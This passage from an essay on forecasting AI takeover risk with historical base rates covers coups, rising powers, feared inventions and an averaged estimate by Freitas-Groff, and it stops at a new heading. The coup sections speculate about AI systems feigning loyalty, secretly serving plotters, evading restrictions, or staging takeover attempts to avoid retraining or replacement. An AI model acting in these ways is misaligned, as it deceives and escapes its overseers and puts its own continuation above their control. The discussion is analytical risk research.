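| Powell and Thyne's data, updated | 491 | 245 | 50% |
| Cline Center, without conspiracies | 880 | 472 | 54% |
| Cline Center, with conspiracies | 1,161 | 472 | 41% |
| Baker and colleagues | 839 | 376 | 45% |

Including conspiracies lowers the coup success rate in the Cline data by 13 percentage points. Baker and colleagues report that all 198 of their "conspiratorial" cases failed, while 71 of the 82 with broad popular support succeeded. The conspiratorial cases probably all failed by definition, because a conspiracy that succeeds is recorded as a successful coup. Forecasters would face the same choice about which cases to include with AI. If they counted every system that developers caught trying to evade its restrictions, the success rate would be very low, but they would learn little from it about systems that developers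 fail to catch.

Coups also succeed often because plotters choose their moment. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* points out that people who fail risk prison, exile or death, so they act only when they have some assurance of success. The model that Baker and colleagues use makes this precise. Suppose a participant gains *b* if the coup succeeds and loses *k* if it fails. Joining is worthwhile only if the probability of success, *P*, satisfies

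*P* > *k* / (*b* + *k*)

Plotters need better than even odds if they would lose as much from failure as they would gain from success, and a chance above 75% if they would lose three times as much. The success rate therefore depends partly on how much risk plotters accept. Baker and colleagues find that coups have become less frequent while the success rate has stayed fairly stable, as we would expect if plotters still wait for good odds but get them less often.

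An AI system might accept quite different odds from human plotters. One that expected its developers to retrain or replace it would have little to lose from a failed attempt, so it might try even when success was unlikely. A more patient system might wait until success was almost certain. Forecasters cannot infer which kind of system to expect from a 50% success rate among human plotters.

The frequency of coups is also hard to transfer. *coups and regimes* puts the 491 attempts at about 4% of the more than 12,000 country-years since 1950 (a country-year is one country observed for one year). Successful coups come to about 2%. At that rate, the United States would have a 40% chance of a successful coup in the next 25 years, which is far too high. Baker and colleagues find that attempts are rarer in richer, more democratic countries and under longer-lasting regimes. Success rates also vary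 widely among countries with many attempts. In Haiti, nine of 13 attempts succeeded, while in Venezuela none of 13 did.

### AI-enabled coups

Recent work on AI uses the history of coups mostly to understand how they work. Forethought notes that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, that mature democracies rarely have them, and that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to carry one out. It argues that AI could remove the main protection mature democracies have, which is that their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Military AI systems could instead be loyal to one person, openly or in secret.

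In AXRP's episode *46* (2025), a podcast interview about the report, Davidson explains why a few battalions can be enough for a coup. He relies on *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, which argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded, for example by capturing a radio station and announcing victory. If nobody objects, even soldiers who support the old government may assume that everyone else has changed sides. Davidson thinks something similar could happen with military AI. If 10% of the systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% might be enough.

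Davidson gives the United States about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup, a figure he calls "very made up". This is an inside-view estimate, built from the steps leading to a coup rather than from the record of past coups, which would give a much lower base rate for mature democracies. He considers some steps likely, such as a few companies developing superintelligence, and suggests that two others might have a 40% chance each. Those two alone give 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, which he treats as roughly 10%. He then says that the total should perhaps be higher, because either a company or the head of government could stage the coup. If each route had an independent 10% chance, the total would be 19%.

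Humans would carry out most of these coups, using AI as an army or adviser. A dictator with obedient AI systems would be a disaster, but not an AI takeover, because a human would still be in control. Forethought describes one way a human coup could lead to an AI takeover. If the AI systems only pretended to be loyal, the plotters might seize power and then lose it to those systems.

A closer analogy compares the AI to the plotters of a coup. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses Chile's coup of September 1973 as a precedent for a sudden takeover by AI. Six months earlier, President Salvador Allende's coalition had increased its share of the vote to 44%, but this support did not protect him once the armed forces turned against him. In June, a tank regiment had also attempted a coup by attacking the presidential palace, but loyal troops stopped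 it the same day. A forecaster who used only the September coup would conclude that such attempts are almost impossible to stop, but including the June attempt gives a success rate of one in two.

Coups, like conquests, offer evidence about how control is lost. But Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if its leaders hold power in one country for just a week, which is far short of a takeover. Most coup leaders inherit a working army, civil service and tax system. An AI system that gained control of one government would still have to keep it and then extend its power much further.

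### Rising and ruling powers

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, studied rivalries in which a rising state challenged a ruling one. He calls the danger of war in these rivalries "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian who thought that Sparta's fear of a rising Athens had made war between them inevitable. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists 16 such rivalries over the past 500 years, of which 12 led to war, a base rate of 75%.

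With only 16 cases, a 95% confidence interval for the rate of war would run from about 48% to 93%, even if the cases were independent and chosen at random. They aren't independent, since Germany's and Japan's wars against the Allies in the 1940s count as separate cases. The Belfer Center also lists other rivalries it might include. If it added ten and only two of them had led to war, the rate would fall from 75% to 54%.

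Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, criticises Allison's work for unclear definitions, for omitting other causes of war and for selection bias. The definitions matter because almost any ambitious state can look like a rising power after it has started a war. Rivalries that ended quietly are easier to overlook, and omitting them would make the war rate too high. Hanania also notes that Allison concedes the set of cases is too small for statistical analysis.

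Nuclear weapons may be an omitted cause. Of the 14 rivalries that began before 1945, 12 ended in war. The two later ones, between the United States and the Soviet Union and between a reunified Germany and its western neighbours, did not. Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next rivalry ends in war at 81% based on the earlier cases and 25% based on the later ones. The later cases are much more like a rivalry between nuclear powers today, but there are only two of them.

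A forecaster could treat AI itself as the rising power and humanity as the ruling one. Allison's 75% would then be the chance of a conflict, not the chance that AI wins it. Several of his rising powers lost their wars, including Germany twice and Japan once. The comparison also assumes that AI systems would act together as a state does, and that humans would notice their rise and see them as rivals, but neither assumption is certain.

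The cases apply more naturally to countries competing over AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) discusses how a state with a decisive advantage in AI could neutralise its opponents through threats or military force. A rival that expected this might attack first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that AI could make one country outgrow another much faster. If an economy half the size of its rival grows by 5% a year and the rival by 2%, it catches up in about 24 years. At 50% and 20%, it catches up in about three. Most of Allison's rivalries developed over decades, which left time for diplomacy as well as war, so they may be a poor guide to a change this fast.

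Used this way, the class informs the first stage more than the others, because fear of a rival is a reason to build superintelligence sooner. It also informs the second stage indirectly, as Forethought expects military competition to encourage governments to deploy AI weapons before they have adequate safeguards. But the frequency of war between rising and ruling powers can't be used as the probability of either stage.

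### What happened to the losers

Most conquered peoples survived, though they suffered terribly. After the fall of Tenochtitlán, Spain imposed its rule on the whole region, including, as Macmillan notes, the groups that had fought alongside Cortés. The Spaniards forced many people to work for them and suppressed local religions. The population collapsed over the following century, mostly because of disease. Even so, more than a million people in Mexico still speak Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs, and millions in the Andes speak Quechua, the main language of the Inca empire.

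Some smaller peoples did not survive. As European settlers spread, the Beothuk of Newfoundland lost access to the coast where they fished, and the last known member died in 1829. A forecaster could in principle count how often conquered peoples disappeared completely, and the rate would be above zero. But anthropologists would disagree about whether to count cases in which a group lost its language and its descendants joined another population.

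The losers of coups and great-power wars have usually done better than conquered peoples. Chile's military government killed or forcibly disappeared about 3,000 people, but the country returned to democracy in 1990. Germany and Japan lost millions of people in the Second World War and their governments fell, but both countries became rich democracies within a few decades.

The winners of conquests and coups often needed the people they had defeated. Spanish rulers wanted miners and taxpayers, and coup leaders need a functioning country. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that eventually gave up power because too much of society had stopped cooperating. The survival of conquered peoples is therefore weak evidence that humans would survive a takeover by a system that no longer needed their labour.

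The winners were also human in every case, so none of these victories could have ended in human extinction. A count of conquests, coups and wars would give an extinction rate of zero however ruthless the winners were. A forecaster can cautiously use this history to estimate the chance of an AI takeover, but needs other evidence to estimate the chance that nobody would survive one.

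## Earlier inventions as a guide to arrival and danger

Earlier attempts to invent something difficult are a better reference class for estimating whether anyone will build a superintelligence than animal extinctions, conquests and coups, which don't help with that question. Earlier inventions also provide evidence about danger, because people feared that some would be catastrophic and none has caused human extinction.

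### A base rate for building AGI

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) tries to find a base rate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. A superintelligence would have to do more than this, so it should be no more likely to arrive by any given date.

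Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI. Each year this person learns how much effort and computing power researchers have put into AI and whether AGI exists yet, but nothing else about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what probability this person should give, at the start of 2021, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

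Under Laplace's rule of succession, 64 years without AGI imply a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance over the next 16 years. Davidson rejects this because the same rule implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The ten-year figure is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials.

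His alternative keeps Laplace's approach but requires the forecaster to choose four inputs:

1. What counts as a trial, such as a year of research.
2. The date when the count starts.
3. The first-trial probability, which is the chance that the very first trial succeeds.
4. The number of "virtual successes", which sets how quickly failures lower the estimate.

If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there are *s* virtual successes, then after *n* failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is

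1 / (*N* + *n*/*s*)

Laplace's rule uses *N* = 2 and *s* = 1. With *N* = 300 and *s* = 1, the forecaster starts with a Beta(1, 299) prior.

The first-trial probability affects the answer most, and Davidson takes it from four reference classes.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability, per year | Davidson's view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven successes, with a median time of 75 years | At least 1/3,000; cautiously 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | Most informative |
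| High-impact technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | Fewer than one in twenty should arrive within ten years | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Two in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 open conjectures solved each year | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The best data come from the class that least resembles AGI, and there are few data on closer cases. The eleven successes also probably overstate the odds, since Davidson chose fields that had achieved their aims. He tries to correct for this by settling on a cautious figure of 1/300, which gives such a project a 25% chance of success within a century. He gives a plausible range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 and says that other people could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

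With one virtual success, the chance of success in the next *T* trials is *T*/(*N* + *n* + *T* − 1). For the 16 years to the end of 2036, that is

16 / (300 + 64 + 15) = 4.2%

A first-trial probability of 1/100 raises the answer to 8.9%, and 1/1,000 lowers it to 1.5%. The other inputs matter less. Using half a virtual success gives 3.6%, and starting with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, a milder version of Haldane's approach, gives 3.2%. The count could also start in 5000 BC, since people have arguably been trying to automate work since ancient times. Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, so the seven millennia before 1956 add only about 139 trials and the answer is 3.1%.

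The example also shows that the decades of failure prove little. A forecaster who starts at 1/1,000 would put the chance of success in 16 years at 1.6% with no failures on record, and at 1.5% after 64 failures. A sceptic who gives AGI a very low probability because researchers have tried and failed since 1956 must therefore have thought it extremely difficult from the start.

### Changing what counts as a trial

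A calendar year may be the wrong unit, because many more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson's second version counts each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He assumes an ordinary research field grows by 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, and AI research grows by about 11% a year.

At those rates, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year of ordinary research. The 64 years of failure count as about 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 40/(300 + 159 + 39), or 8%. The forecast rises because the additional future trials raise it by more than the additional past failures lower it.

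The third version counts each 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system. The price of computation fell by a factor of about 100 billion between 1956 and 2020. Davidson expected it to fall another hundredfold by 2036, and expected spending on the largest training run to rise from under $5 million to between $100 million and $100 billion.

Davidson also had to decide how many doublings of computation count as one doubling of research. He chose five, partly because better algorithms had cut the computation needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold, or about five and a half halvings, while the total amount of AI research roughly doubled. This version gives about 10%. He raised it to 15% after considering how much computation human brains and evolution have performed, and after giving half the weight to counts that start much later than 1956.

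| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a later start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The central estimate nearly quadruples from the first row to the last, although every row uses the same history. Davidson combined the three versions, included a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. His full range for 2036 was 1% to 18%.

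### How the forecast has aged

Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. It did not arrive, so a forecaster still using his method would now consider AGI by 2036 less likely than they would have in 2021. Yet AI systems improved enormously over those years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing trends have all moved towards earlier dates.

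Davidson's method, by contrast, deliberately leaves out evidence of partial progress. A system that could do 95% of human cognitive work would count as another failure to develop AGI. Davidson lists this as a weakness and presents his result as a prior for forecasters to update. Evidence 20 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it is not would raise his probability of AGI by that year from 4.6% to 49%, so a forecaster who finds recent progress convincing could start from his estimate and end up far above it.

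In a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma and colleagues value the method less for its dates than as a check on more technical models, which may all share the same errors. This seems about right. But they also place the method's central estimates between the 2030s and the middle of the century, which is hard to reconcile with Davidson's own estimate of a 20% chance by 2100.

A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a 2022 visual guide from the research group Epoch AI, called the method useless, arguing that AGI research has no clear first trial whose probability could tell us anything about later ones. Davidson accepts that research is not literally a series of independent trials. He compared his model with one in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After about 50 years, the two models gave yearly chances of AGI within a factor of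 two of each other.

That addresses the complaint about the mathematics, but the complaint about the number remains. A first-trial probability of 1/300 means that AGI has an even chance of arriving within about 300 years of the start. Someone still has to judge whether AGI is that hard, and the four reference classes only loosely constrain that judgment.

Past predictions of AI are an even worse reference class. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 of them, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts' and from forecasts that had already failed. Many forecasters put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the forecast. Every failed prediction so far was too early, but this doesn't show that AGI always takes longer than people expect, because a prediction that is too late can't fail until AGI arrives.

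### Inventions that people feared

The record of feared inventions looks more reassuring. People have expected several inventions to cause a catastrophe, and humanity has survived them all, so the argument is that it will probably survive AI too. Laplace's rule can turn a count of these inventions into a probability. The reliability of that estimate depends on why each feared disaster didn't happen.

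In 1942, physicists working on the atomic bomb considered whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it could not, and the first test, in 1945, confirmed this. Because the disaster was never possible, avoiding it is little evidence about the danger of a technology that works differently. The episode does show that experts can sometimes rule out a danger in advance, but they can also get such calculations wrong. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in part of the fuel.

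Other fears led people to take precautions. In 1974, biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments, which combine genetic material from different organisms, because the work might create dangerous microbes. They agreed on safety rules the following year and later relaxed many of them when the work proved safer than they had feared. Also in 1974, chemists warned that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. That danger was real, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the gases. A list of feared inventions that did not end in catastrophe would include both cases, but only in the second did people clearly avoid catastrophe because they responded.

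Suppose half of all feared inventions would cause a catastrophe if nobody took precautions, and precautions prevent nine in ten of those catastrophes. Each invention then has a 5% chance of ending badly, and the chance that 20 in a row end well is 36%. If none of the inventions was dangerous, that chance is 100%. Twenty good outcomes therefore favour the explanation that the inventions were harmless over the explanation that precautions worked by less than three to one. But for a new invention without effective precautions, the chance of catastrophe is zero under the first explanation and 50% under the second.

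An optimist could reasonably reply that people usually took precautions in time in the past, and will do so with AI as well. But the precautions in these cases worked partly because nobody had to get everything right at once. Biologists could contain a microbe in a laboratory, and governments could still act after the ozone layer had begun to thin. If a superintelligence escaped human control, people might not get a second attempt.

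The number of feared inventions also depends on who decides what counts as feared. A fear might qualify because a few experts took it seriously, because the public panicked or because a newspaper printed it. A looser rule adds more harmless inventions to the list, which lowers the estimated risk from the next one. Freitas Groff's restriction to plausibly alleged extinction threats excludes the silliest cases, but someone still has to decide how plausible each fear was at the time, which may be hard for people who already know how the invention turned out.

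### What a false alarm proves

A few past false alarms do not show whether AI is another one. Yet in everyday arguments about AI, people usually name one or two fears that came to nothing, such as overpopulation or global cooling, rather than trying to make a full list of past fears, and conclude that AI will be fine too. Scott Alexander objects that other fears came true, and that people worried too little about some real dangers, including tobacco and leaded petrol.

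Alexander considers two more charitable versions of the argument. The speaker might cite a single false alarm to show that warnings are sometimes wrong, but this refutes only someone completely certain of disaster. Or the speaker might cite it to remind listeners of many similar cases, but would then have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers. Alexander doubts that anyone has shown this.

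The example might still count as a small piece of evidence, depending on how the speaker found it. Someone looking for a false alarm would find one whether 90 of 100 past alarms were false or only ten, so an example found this way does not help to distinguish between the two cases. An alarm picked at random would be much more informative, because it would be nine times as likely to be false in the first case.

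Alexander applies the same standard to an argument for taking AI risk seriously. Stuart Russell likes to recount that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but without knowing how often experts are wrong, we can't use it as a base rate for whether someone will build a superintelligence.

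Even the examples can be hard to classify. One critic cited old fears about coffee, which now sound absurd, but Alexander notes that some rulers disliked coffee houses because they thought people would plot revolutions there, and people did. In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that overpopulation would cause hundreds of millions of people to starve in the 1970s. This did not happen, partly because farmers adopted new crop varieties and used more fertiliser. His prediction was clearly wrong, but that does not show that the danger would have passed without those changes.

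A complete list of doom predictions would avoid the problem of hand-picked examples, and it would probably show that most were false. That would be a good reason to give little weight to a warning alone, but it would not make the danger less likely than if nobody had warned of it. A smoke alarm that often goes off when someone makes toast is weak evidence of a fire, but a fire is no less likely when it sounds than when it is silent. The failure of earlier predictions is a reason to examine the arguments about AI instead of trusting the people who make them, and the forecast then depends on the inside view.

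### The Industrial Revolution

Many people who expect AI to transform the economy compare it with the Industrial Revolution. Sarma and colleagues report that the common term "transformative AI" originally meant AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

Two cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the result depends heavily on how the forecaster measures time. Two revolutions in the roughly 12,000 years since farming began average about one every 6,000 calendar years. Davidson also assumes two past transformations, but he makes the probability proportional to technological progress, which is much faster now than in ancient times. This puts the chance of another transformation at about 1 in 130 per year today. He uses this figure as an upper limit for AGI because a different technology could bring the next transformation, and he concedes that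 AGI might have a larger effect than any past development.

The spread of industrial technology also gives some idea of how quickly AI might be adopted. According to Sarma and colleagues, when American factories adopted electricity, productivity took two to four decades to rise across the sector. A similar delay with AI would give people time to notice that they were losing control and to respond. But software spreads much faster than electric motors did. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and more capable AI systems might help speed up their own adoption.

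The Industrial Revolution offers almost no evidence about whether humans would lose control to AI. Steam engines and power looms could not plan or pursue goals, so none of them could have tried to take over. The absence of takeovers therefore provides no base rate for machines that could try.

Machines changed which people held power. Industrial countries used steamships and modern weapons to conquer much of Africa and Asia. At home, factory owners still needed workers, who could strike, and this probably helped workers win higher wages and the vote. AI that could do nearly all work would remove this source of influence, even if it never tried to seize power.

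Horses are a closer precedent for workers whom the economy no longer needs. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors, lorries and cars replaced them. But horses had no control to lose, so their decline is better evidence of what might happen to people after they lose control than of how likely they are to lose it.

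## One attempt to combine the classes into a single estimate

A forecaster who thinks that animal extinctions, earlier inventions and known natural hazards all bear on AI risk needs a way to combine them. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff sorted dozens of estimates into six reference classes and averaged them into a prior for the risk from superhuman AGI. He knew of no earlier attempt. The study won a second prize of $37,500 in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, but Schukraft notes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

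Freitas-Groff put the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with an average of 0.03% to 4%. He estimated that AGI would control 5% to 60% of humanity's present resources, with an average of 16% to 26%. He calls the work rough, and some of the numbers are wrong, but he lists most of his inputs, so readers can see which choices produce his estimates.

### The six classes

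He gives the most weight to newly dominant species. This class includes the share of large animals that died out after humans arrived, and the effect of introduced mammals on island birds. Known extinction risks come next. These are dangers that someone has estimated from data, such as asteroids, exploding stars and bioterrorism. He gives much less weight to past inventions, incidents with current AI systems and product defects.

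The table shows his figures for extinction within fifty years.

| Class | Lowest and highest estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Known extinction risks | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Past inventions, best estimate | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Past inventions, upper limit | 5.5% to 48.7% | 31.4% | 33.4% |
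| Current AI incidents | 0 to 0.104% | 0.072% | 0.139% |
| Product defects | 1 in 4.8 billion to 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.065% |
| Weighted average of the classes | – | 3.75% | 0.032% |

The estimates for product defects differ by a factor of nearly three billion. The highest is the share of car models that manufacturers recall for any reason, and the lowest is the chance of dying from a recalled piece of meat. Forecasters would have to decide which of these is more like a fatal flaw in AGI before they could learn much from the class.

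For current AI, he fitted twelve statistical curves to the few deaths in a public database of AI incidents and extended the curves to eight billion deaths. Nine curves gave a yearly probability of zero, and none passed a test of how well it fitted the data. He reasonably considers this class uninformative about extinction.

The sixth class, governments and corporations, appears only in the estimates of control. He treats these organisations as a kind of superhuman intelligence because they combine many minds.

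| Class | What it measures | Lowest and highest estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of land, living matter and wildlife | Near 0 to 50% | 5.99% | 0.014% |
| Governments and corporations | Share of spending, jobs, assets and citizens | 4.7% to 50% | 20% | 29.4% |
| Past inventions | Chance that a major invention transforms the world | 1.25% to 17.8% | 13.7% | 9.2% |
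| Current AI | Forecast share of the economy | 34.3% to 69.3% | 30.5% | 55.8% |
| Weighted average of the classes | – | – | 15.7% | 25.8% |

These estimates also depend on what he chose to measure. Humans use about half of the world's land, but by his figures humans and their domestic animals and plants make up 0.016% of the world's living matter. Both are reasonable measures of how much humans have taken over, but the first is about 3,000 times the second.

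### Ten years, fifty years or a single event

Freitas-Groff calculates each risk over ten years, over fifty years, and for a single event regardless of how long it takes. Across the classes, the arithmetic mean for extinction is 1.0% over ten years, 3.75% over fifty and 5.0% per event. The geometric means are 0.007%, 0.03% and 0.13%.

The time limits fit the species class poorly, because the first fifty years after a new species appeared would include almost no extinctions. But AI might act much faster, so he also measures time in computations instead of years. He estimates how much computing human brains had done by the time the large animals died out, and gives AI systems about a 25% chance of doing as much within ten years. He treats it as certain within fifty.

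His fifty-year figure mixes the two clocks. The ordinary calendar alone would give a fifty-year risk near zero from this class, so most of the 6.69% depends on an inside-view judgment about how fast AI would act.

Counting events is also difficult because "AI" could mean one company's system or everybody's. He finds that 11% of major AI companies have had a critical incident, which would be one company in nine. If nine companies each ran an independent risk of one in nine, the chance of at least one incident would be 1 − (8/9)⁹, or 65%. The same record therefore supports a forecast of 11% for one developer and 65% for the whole industry.

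### Two ways to average

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of estimates. For the geometric mean, Freitas-Groff converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root for *n* estimates and converts the result back to a probability. He applies his weights in both calculations.

Three of his species estimates show how far apart the two rules can be. He takes the share of large animal species that died out after humans arrived as 50%. Humans are one of eight living great ape species, and he knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused, so the average per great ape species is 6.25%. Averaging over all 450 primate species instead gives 0.11%. The arithmetic mean of the three estimates is 18.8%, while the geometric mean is 3.3%. If the lowest estimate were a hundred times smaller, the arithmetic mean would hardly change,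 but the geometric mean would fall to 0.7%.

This is why the species row's arithmetic mean (6.69%) is about 13 times its geometric mean (0.524%). The arithmetic mean mostly reflects the few large estimates for humans, while the geometric mean gives far more weight to the small estimates for apes and primates.

A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces estimates of zero with the smallest non-zero estimate in the class, and estimates of one with the largest estimate below one. The known extinction risks include the possibility that the vacuum of space collapses, which is no more than 1 in 10⁶⁶⁰ a year according to his source. With that number included, the unweighted geometric mean of the class's sixteen yearly estimates would be about 1 in 10⁴⁸. He treats it as a zero and replaces it, which raises the mean to roughly 1 in 50 million.

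Forecasters disagree about which mean to use. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean, partly because geometric averages may not add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric rule gives each event 32.5%, for a total of only 97.5%, while the arithmetic rule gives each a third. Readers replied that on the forecasting site Metaculus, averages of log odds, which are equivalent to the geometric rule, have predicted single yes-or-no questions better than averages of probabilities.

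The Metaculus evidence comes from people who had each considered the whole question. Reference classes are more like rival models, of which perhaps one is roughly right. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that the arithmetic mean is the correct way to combine such models, and this seems right. If a forecaster gives the species class a 50% chance of being the right model and thinks it implies a 7% risk, the total should be at least 3.5%, even if every other class implies almost no risk.

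### What the weights do

Freitas-Groff starts from equal weights, reduces them for estimates that largely repeat one another, and occasionally adjusts them by intuition. Giving 50% of the weight to species, 40% to known extinction risks and 10% to the other four rows together comes close to his overall results, with an arithmetic mean of 4.3% and a geometric mean of 0.03%.

With these weights, the species class supplies more than three-quarters of the arithmetic mean. The known extinction risks add almost nothing to the arithmetic mean but greatly lower the geometric mean. Someone who thinks AI doesn't belong with asteroids and supernovae could drop that class and rescale the other weights. This would raise the arithmetic mean from 4.3% to 7.1%, less than a factor of two, and the geometric mean from 0.03% to 0.6%, a factor of nearly 20.

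He expects the class of known risks to give too low an estimate for AI, since an agent with goals, unlike an asteroid, could hunt down survivors. This is a good reason to doubt that class, and also a reason to prefer the arithmetic mean, which a low estimate pulls down less.

### Reproducing an invention figure

For past inventions, he went through a historical timeline and picked out those for which he could imagine a story ending in something like extinction. He then grouped them into categories. His fifty-year figures imply nine categories, none of which caused human extinction. Under the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), the chance that the next one does is

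(0.5 + 0) / (0.5 + 0.5 + 9) = 0.5/10 = 5%

If he counts individual inventions instead of categories, his figures imply 81 of them, and the estimate falls to 0.5/82, or 0.61%. In his third method, he takes the share of emerging technologies that people now plausibly call extinction risks and assumes that a similar share of past inventions would have seemed as threatening. This implies about seven past threats and gives an estimate of 6.3%.

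He also calculates an upper limit, the extinction rate at which such a long run of harmless inventions would have only a 1% chance of happening. For nine categories, the limit is 1 − 0.01^(1/9), or 40%, so nine good outcomes rule out only extinction rates higher than that.

The prior affects the estimate about as much as the count does. With nine categories, Laplace's rule gives 1/11, or 9.1%. A forecaster who starts with even odds that no invention can cause extinction, and otherwise follows Laplace, gets 1/11 × 1/11, or 0.8%. Freitas-Groff thinks his 5% should perhaps be an upper bound, because the Jeffreys prior starts from even odds of extinction and leaves out everything else we know, including how long humans have survived.

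### Checking the arithmetic

An ordinary geometric mean cannot exceed the arithmetic mean of the same numbers with the same weights, but the geometric mean is higher in five rows of the two tables. Four of these rows are individual classes, each with a different reason for the discrepancy, and the fifth is the weighted average for AI control.

- **Current AI incidents.** He replaces the zeros only when calculating the geometric mean. If he had also replaced them for the arithmetic mean, it would be 0.16%, just above the geometric mean of 0.14%. The stated maximum of 0.104% is the ten-year figure, and the fifty-year maximum should be about 0.5%.
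- **Upper limit for past inventions.** The 33.4% seems to be the odds, 0.334 to 1, which he did not convert back. The corresponding probability is 25%.
- **Governments and corporations.** A geometric mean of odds can exceed the arithmetic mean when some values are close to 100%. One of his measures of government power is the share of people who are citizens of a state, which is 99.9%, or odds of 999 to 1. Without weights or an adjustment for time, the seven measures have an arithmetic mean of 46% and a geometric mean of 60%. Leaving out citizenship lowers them to 37% and 34%.
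- **AI's share of the economy.** The arithmetic mean of 30.5% is lower than the stated minimum of 34.3%, which no weighted average can be. The seven estimates behind it run from 52% to 69% and have a simple average of 58%. His weights may have added up to about half instead of one.

The study's figures for species are also inconsistent. The summary gives 6.69% and 0.524%, but the section on species gives 8.24% and 0.907%. The study does not explain the difference, which is small compared with the gap between the two kinds of mean.

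One of his main results, the fifty-year weighted average for AI control, probably contains a more serious mistake. The geometric mean is 0.8% over ten years and 3.3% over all time, so the fifty-year figure should fall between them, but he gives 25.8%. If the species class gets a third of the weight and the other three classes share the rest equally, the ten-year mean is 0.9%, close to his figure, and the fifty-year mean is 2.6%. He may have misplaced a decimal point, or he may have copied the wrong cell, because 25.8% appears in the ten-year table as the arithmetic mean for AI's share of the economy.

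With the same weights and 58% as AI's share of the economy, the arithmetic mean for control would be about 22%. His average would then change from 16–26% to roughly 3–22%.

The wide range for extinction, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, is harder to check. Neither limit is the minimum or maximum of any class in the fifty-year table, where individual estimates run from zero to 67%. The limits seem to reflect his judgment of which results to take seriously.

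### Why control comes out likelier than extinction

Even after these corrections, AI control scores far higher than extinction under either kind of mean. Freitas-Groff says this surprised him. He attributes the gap to history, which contains many examples of a powerful newcomer taking a large share of resources and of inventions transforming the world, but none of human extinction. Current AI also looks set to take over much of the work that people do.

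Part of the gap arises because his extinction figures are probabilities, while most of his control figures are shares. If AI systems were certain to run 20% of the economy under reliable human supervision, the control estimate would be 20%, even though nobody had lost control and the chance of a takeover was much lower than 20%. In the comments on the study, he agreed that people could keep their autonomy if they decided what the AI systems did with the resources. He guessed, in what he called rough and nebulous terms, that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10% of the future.

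The invention class mixes the two kinds of figure, because he averages a probability (a 13.7% chance that an invention transforms the world) with shares of land and assets. Electricity transformed the world without controlling any of it, so this class provides little evidence about the second of the three stages, loss of control.

The gap suggests that forecasters should not use an extinction estimate as a measure of everything that could go wrong. Freitas-Groff thinks that a future in which people survive but AI stops them, by force or manipulation, from ever leaving the Earth could be ten times as likely as extinction. He expects the risk of existential catastrophe to lie between his two sets of figures.

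### Someone has already built the AGI

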